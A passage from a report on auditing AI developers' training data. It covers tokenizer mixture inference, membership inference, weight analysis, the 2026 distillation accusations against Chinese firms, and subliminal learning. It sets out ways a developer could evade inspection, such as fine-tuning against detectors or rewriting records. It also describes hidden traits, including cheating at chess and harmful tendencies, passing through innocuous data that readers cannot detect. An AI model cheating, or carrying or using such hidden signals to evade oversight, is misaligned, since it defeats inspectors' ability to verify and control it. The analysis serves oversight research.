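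The confusion may not matter to an inspector interested in the developer's aims, since developers do much of the work of shaping a model for its purpose in post-training. But the topics of a model's output are a poor guide to what it can do. Less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's output was about law, the lowest share of the four model families, although Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than the others on tests of legal work. The topics also differed little between models that share a design. Two versions of the largest Qwen model, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason at length, had a similarity of 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical topics.

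One way to avoid the effects of post-training is to ask the developer for a checkpoint from the end of pretraining. This would bring the method closer to the conditions in which it works, but it would exclude fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where a developer would be most likely to use research trajectories. It also requires the developer's cooperation, and a developer willing to share private checkpoints might agree to a more direct inspection of the data.

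A developer who knew about the method could probably defeat it. A modest amount of fine-tuning might teach a model to answer neutral prompts with ordinary web text without changing its other abilities. Nobody has published a test of LLMSurgeon against a developer trying to defeat it.

### Membership inference

An older approach, membership inference, tests whether a particular document was in the training data. Most versions rely on a model's tendency to predict text slightly better if it has already seen it. Choi and colleagues' memorization test also relies on this effect, but most of the effect has usually faded by the time the model is finished.

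Researchers measure these methods by their AUC, the probability that a document from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, and the best reached only 0.68. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested methods on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It compared documents already used in training with documents due to appear later in the same run, so that the two groups would differ only in whether the models had been trained on them. No method did significantly better than guessing.

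That precaution matters because a method can appear to work when it is only detecting a difference between the two groups of documents, such as one being newer. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, some scores changed by as much as 0.42, and none of the methods that work without labeled examples was robust.

Shi and colleagues found that the methods worked best on mid-training data, and traced this to its carefully selected mathematics, which was far easier to detect than other kinds of text. Research trajectories are also specialized and come late in training, so they might be easier to detect than average, but this is a guess.

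An inspector could also combine many weak results. If a developer had secretly used a published set of 17,000 research trajectories, the average score over the whole set might stand out clearly even with an AUC of 0.68. But the inspector would need to compare that score with the average for similar trajectories that were certainly not in the training data. The approach fails if the developer generated its own trajectories and kept them private, because the inspector would have no documents to test.

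Adding up membership results does not reveal the mixture either. Luo and colleagues tried this with 11 methods, taking 5,000 documents from each domain and counting how many each method flagged. On LLaMA-1, several methods scored about 35%, the same as guessing that all six domains had equal shares. The methods had flagged similar numbers of documents in every domain, so the counts showed almost nothing about each domain's share of the training data.

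### Clues in the tokenizer

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover a developer's data mixture with surprising precision from the most common type of tokenizer. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and many companies publish theirs so that customers can estimate their costs.

Such a tokenizer starts with single bytes, roughly one per letter. It finds the adjacent pair that appears most often in a collection of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common. In the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in code but rare elsewhere.

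Each merge limits what the mixture could have been. If αᵢ is the share of category i and cᵢ(x) is how often the pair x appears in a sample of that category, then for the chosen pair m and every other pair p:

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

Hayase and colleagues collected these conditions over thousands of merges and searched for the shares that came closest to satisfying all of them. On tokenizers they had trained themselves, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for a mixture of five languages and a little over 1 point for five kinds of English text and code, which share more vocabulary. When they used Wikipedia samples to estimate a ten-language mixture for a tokenizer trained on web pages, the error grew roughly a hundredfold, to almost 2 points.

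"Data Mixture Inference" estimated that the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63% code and only 0.2% academic text. OpenAI used the same tokenizer for GPT-4, a general model. An inspector who took these figures for GPT-3.5's own data mixture might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was building a programming tool and cared little about science.

A developer can train a model and its tokenizer on different text. The estimate for LLaMA's tokenizer was 23% books and 11% web pages, whereas Meta reported that the model's data was about 4.5% books and 82% web pages. Many developers also reuse existing tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with all 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, and OLMo uses one that EleutherAI trained on a public dataset for an earlier model, GPT-NeoX. In these cases, the tokenizer mostly provides evidence about another developer's data.

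Developers can now remove this source of information fairly easily. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) showed that a tokenizer can work without its list of merges. The remaining vocabulary does not record the order of the merges, so it is harder to use for estimating the data mixture. The tokenizer is also made before the model and does not change when the developer adds research trajectories at the end of training.

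### Predicting the mixture from weights

The weights contain more information than a sample of the model's writing, and an inspector can download them if the developer has released the model openly. In October 2026, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a neural network to analyze the weights of other networks, in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*. This is difficult because a model's internal units can be put in many different orders, which changes the list of weights but not what the model does. The researchers therefore represented each model as a graph of connected units, in which the order makes no difference.

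Wolanowsky and colleagues tested this on language models with 90,000 to 150,000 parameters, each trained on a different mix of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. The predicted shares were wrong by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for methods that treat the weights as a plain list. In a related test on models with 3 to 5 million parameters, the system was 86% accurate at detecting whether a model had been fine-tuned. They describe these tasks as small-scale proxies for auditing real models. The smallest GPT-2 has more than 800 times as many parameters as the largest model in the mixture test.

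A month later, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) reported much better results on larger models in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*. They trained 300 GPT-2 models with 51 million to 355 million parameters on different blends of web pages, books, mathematics, code and French. Their system learned how the models' weights vary with the blend. Given a model trained on a blend it had not seen, the system picked the right blend from 85 candidates 94–97% of the time.

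But this was an easy case. All the models of a given size shared the first 85% of training and received their own blends only in the last 15%, so most of the differences between them came from the data. The method that compressed the weights had also used every model, including the test models. An inspector repeating this on a real model would need a checkpoint from before the final stage and enough computing power to train dozens of copies from it.

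The starting checkpoint is sometimes public, because many developers fine-tune an openly released model, as the daVinci-Dev and MidTool teams did with Qwen. An inspector can then compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) blends the two sets of weights in different proportions to approximate the checkpoints in between, and infers the fine-tuning mixture from how the model changes across them. The average error per domain was 10 percentage points in the best result for GPT-2, and 5 points for BERT, an older kind of language model.

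In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched for text instead of estimating shares. They used the two sets of weights to identify documents in a large public collection that would have changed the model in a similar way to the unknown data. In one test, the unknown data had taught a model to sort news articles by subject. A model trained on the documents they found sorted 80% of articles correctly, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real data.

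The documents taught much the same skill as the ones the developer had used, though they were different documents. That could be enough for an inspector, who cares more about the data's purpose than its exact wording. An inspector could add published research trajectories and ordinary software trajectories to the collection and see which better explained the change in a model's weights. But separating those two kinds of trajectories is far harder than sorting news, and the inspector would have no weights to compare if the developer never released its research model.

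## Distillation and synthetic data as substitutes for revealing data

A developer that expects an inspector to look for records of AI experiments could try to teach its model the same skills with data that looks ordinary. It could train on another model's outputs instead of the original records, have a model rewrite the records until their origin no longer shows, or leave them out and rely on general code and mathematics. Looking for the records is worthwhile only if these substitutes work less well, are more expensive, or add to the developer's risk of being caught.

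### Learning from another model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next token. Nathan Lambert, an Olmo 3 researcher, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't expose those probabilities. An outsider therefore has to train on the text alone.

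ML-AutoResearch used distillation to train smaller models on GPT-5's attempts, but the text was plainly about AI experiments. A developer with something to hide would want to get the same result from outputs on ordinary subjects, and there is some evidence that this is possible. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's own finding that a model distilled from a leading one can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to distillation passing on general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. If AI research works the same way, an inspector might find no research records because the developer never needed any. But Anthropic gives no figures for this finding, and it has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models.

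Distillation also leaves developers with much of the work still to do. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers mostly use a teacher's answers to perhaps a million prompts to get a model started in a new area, and then have to make and filter more data and run a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks distillation accounts for a shrinking share of final performance as reinforcement learning grows. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that a teacher's outputs give a model a very good start at reasoning but are not the main source of Chinese companies' progress.

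Choosing a teacher is harder than picking the strongest model. Lambert writes that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. A teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse. A developer trying to copy a research agent would probably have to train several students to find which teacher suits its model.

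At least one company seems to have forgone distillation despite thinking it would help. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven Chinese companies, including those three. The counts in the table cover different periods, so they are not a ranking.

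| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
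| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

There is no count for SenseTime, the seventh company. Lawfare gives a smaller figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, from an earlier letter to US lawmakers. The periods overlap only partly, so both figures could be right.

Lambert guessed that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the February totals for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets had about 20 billion. At the same length, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or up to about two-thirds of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Many of the exchanges may have been much shorter, and Alibaba may have discarded most of them.

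Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched Moonshot's request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The claims are specific, but outsiders cannot check them without Anthropic's logs.

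Other American companies made similar accusations with less detail. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini and an OpenAI memo to Congress accusing DeepSeek. In September, OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign that involved 15,000 suspicious users by late July, and that people working for Moonshot were behind a core part of it. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

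On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique.

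Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about Anthropic's accusation in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic accused three months later.

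In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. Other critics said that nobody had produced evidence and that a model's outputs are not under copyright.

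Xian's point about timing is a good argument that Fable 5 played no part in K3, and Lambert also thinks it probably didn't. But the timing doesn't settle whether Moonshot used older Claude models. Anthropic's September figures for Moonshot start in May, and Anthropic says the campaigns targeted its Opus models.

How much the student models gained from distillation is still disputed. In April, Kratsios himself wrote that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models through distillation, but could sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese models. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the transcripts, which only the accused companies could do.

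### Tracing where the data came from

The strongest published evidence in these disputes comes from the teacher's account records, not from the student's training data or weights. The student's answers sometimes contain a clue. Lambert says some Chinese models call themselves Claude because of distillation, since a phrase that is common in the training text will turn up in the model's answers. But a model might also pick up the phrase from web pages that quote Claude, and a developer could easily delete it from the data.

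Developers can also get the data through intermediaries. Anthropic says that some services reselling access to Claude secretly save their customers' conversations and sell them, and that SenseTime bought transcripts from outside vendors. An inspector at SenseTime might find an invoice and a folder of programming conversations, with no record of which model wrote the answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge, then saved the replies. A developer could truthfully describe the resulting data as conversations with its users.

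A model used as a teacher may itself have learned from another model's outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes a lawful case in which the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling. If Moonshot had trained K2.5 on Claude's outputs, which nobody has shown, some of what Inkling learned would have come from Claude, even though Thinking Machines had never used Claude. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, anyone building on those models would benefit from Claude's reasoning without having any Claude transcripts in their own data.

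The account records also show work that a list of training data would not. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning tasks and study new model designs. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor training runs. For an inspector interested in automated AI research, this is much more direct evidence than millions of coding transcripts. But the records belong to an American company, and they cover only the developers that used its models.

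### Rewriting the records

Developers commonly use models to rewrite training text, as in the data for Olmo 3, daVinci-Dev and MidTool. The accused companies did it too. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning transcripts in 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June. Xiaomi had Claude turn long conversations into tidier ones, writing both the developer's side and the model's. The companies apparently wanted better data, but rewriting also removes wording that could link a document to its source, so an inspector who checked for exact copies of known research trajectories would miss the rewritten ones.

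Rewriting a small collection would take very little time. At Lambert's rates, the ML-AutoResearch trajectories would be at most 56,000 exchanges. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that would cover those 56,000 in about half an hour.

The loss is more likely to be in quality. A record of an experiment is useful because it connects settings to scores and shows what the agent did next. An inspector who reads for meaning should still recognize an AI experiment if the rewritten version keeps those connections, but if it changes them enough to look like something else, the student model may no longer learn how to run experiments. Nobody seems to have published measurements of this trade-off for research trajectories, so the size of the loss is a guess.

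### Relying on general code and mathematics

A developer could avoid both problems by using no research records. AiScientist's success with general models suggests that this can work well, as does Anthropic's finding about biology and cyber capabilities.

However, Lambert says American companies are far ahead on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, even though the best open models are strong overall. General training had apparently not closed the gap, and he gives this as an example of an area where a starting set of answers from a leading model would probably help a lot. If AI research resembles physics in this respect, a developer that trained only on code and mathematics would fall behind one that also trained on research records. No published experiment appears to have compared the two approaches using the same model and the same amount of data, so the size of the difference is unknown.

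### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A careful reader should still be able to find signs of a skill in rewritten training data, because the text has to teach that skill. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., July 2025) describes an exception, in which a student model picks up a trait from text unrelated to the trait.

Their main experiment goes roughly like this:

1. Tell a model that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
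2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The results were similar for other animals and for trees, and when the training data was computer code or worked mathematics instead of numbers. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

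Cloud and colleagues then tried to find the trait in the data by reading many examples themselves and by asking language models to classify the text, but neither approach worked reliably. An AI inspector that judged each document by its meaning would presumably fail too.

The effect depended on the two models being closely related. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

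Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. The idea is easiest to see when training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a small change d turns the original into the teacher. On any training text, the outputs of the two models then differ by about Jd, where J records how the outputs respond to each weight. A small training step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply the step by d:

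d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The argument applies only if the models start from the same weights, and it covers only one small step. It does not establish how strongly any particular trait will pass to the student.

The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in April 2026. According to a DAIR.AI Academy summary, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, this version adds a test in which traits passed between small handwritten-digit recognition networks with different starting weights. Traits may therefore sometimes pass between unrelated models. The researchers called the tested traits simplistic and the mechanism unclear, according to Nature Asia.

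### More complex abilities

A preference for owls is much simpler than an ability to do research. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*, again with a teacher and student built from the same model.

| What the teacher could or would do | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the outputs of a random neural network (share of variation explained) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
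| Count letters in a list of words | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answer in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | – | 23.5% | 0% for men's names |
| Try to cheat at chess | 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

In the first test, the teacher came closest to passing on a new ability. The original model could not do the task at all, but the student learned part of it from word lists and answers to unrelated instructions. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but they were no better than guesses. A student did learn letter counting from text alone, though the original model could already do it to some extent.

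A developer using its own teacher model would have the teacher's output probabilities, which a developer copying a rival's commercial model would not. An inspector who reads only the text would not see these probabilities, and should ask whether the developer stored any. None of the tests involved AI research, and every student model remained worse than its teacher, so it is still speculative that a developer could secretly train a research agent on lists of numbers.

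The effect may also be weaker in ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students fine-tuned with LoRA, the added-weights method also used in *VeriLoRA*. With a suitable number of added weights, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training, the figure fell to 12.9%. When the researchers trained all of the weights in the usual way, the effect disappeared.

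Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, so their results do not answer this objection. Developers normally train all the weights in pretraining and mid-training, which suggests that hidden transfer is mainly a concern for some kinds of fine-tuning. Results also vary a good deal between models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the strength of transfer depended on the animal, the model and how the teacher produced its numbers. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to students in all eight new tasks tested.

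An inspector with access to the model has better options than reading the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that comparing a model's internal activity before and after training can bring out the hidden behavior. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a way to identify and block the transfer without hurting the student's performance on its task. A simpler precaution is to ask which model wrote each synthetic dataset and whether that model shares a starting checkpoint with the student. The two would share one if a developer trained a specialist version of its own model and used it to write data for the next version.

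### What substitution costs a developer

Synthetic data can usually substitute for revealing data only if a teacher model already has the intended ability. A developer that is behind can easily find such a teacher, but the first developer to build a good automated researcher would have no existing model to distill. It would have to train the teacher itself, and the teacher's data might then include the research records. An inspector who finds only synthetic text should therefore ask to examine the model that generated it. Student models sometimes outperform their teachers, so the teacher's ability is not a strict limit. Lambert believes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

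Large-scale copying also attracts attention. OpenAI first noticed the campaign against its models on July 1 and had shut it down by July 28. EconoTimes reports that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to early results Anthropic published in October. But a developer may not need much data. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter for a general model. At his rates, they would still contain about three to seven times as much text as the ML-AutoResearch trajectories.

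A developer that runs an openly released model on its own chips leaves no records with a supplier. Lambert thinks such models are now strong enough to serve as teachers and may be easier to learn from. An inspector would then have to rely on the developer's own computing records, which could show that its machines had generated a large amount of text.

Commitments made before training would stop a developer from declaring more innocent data afterwards. But the developer could commit to the rewritten data from the start, because a commitment fixes the text but not its origin. To cover the origin, the developer could also commit to the source documents, the prompts and the model that did the rewriting. A verifier could then pick passages at random, give the declared model the declared prompt, and check whether it was likely to produce that text. The verifier would have to be able to run that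 model, so if it belongs to a rival company that only sells access to it, the verifier would need that company's help.
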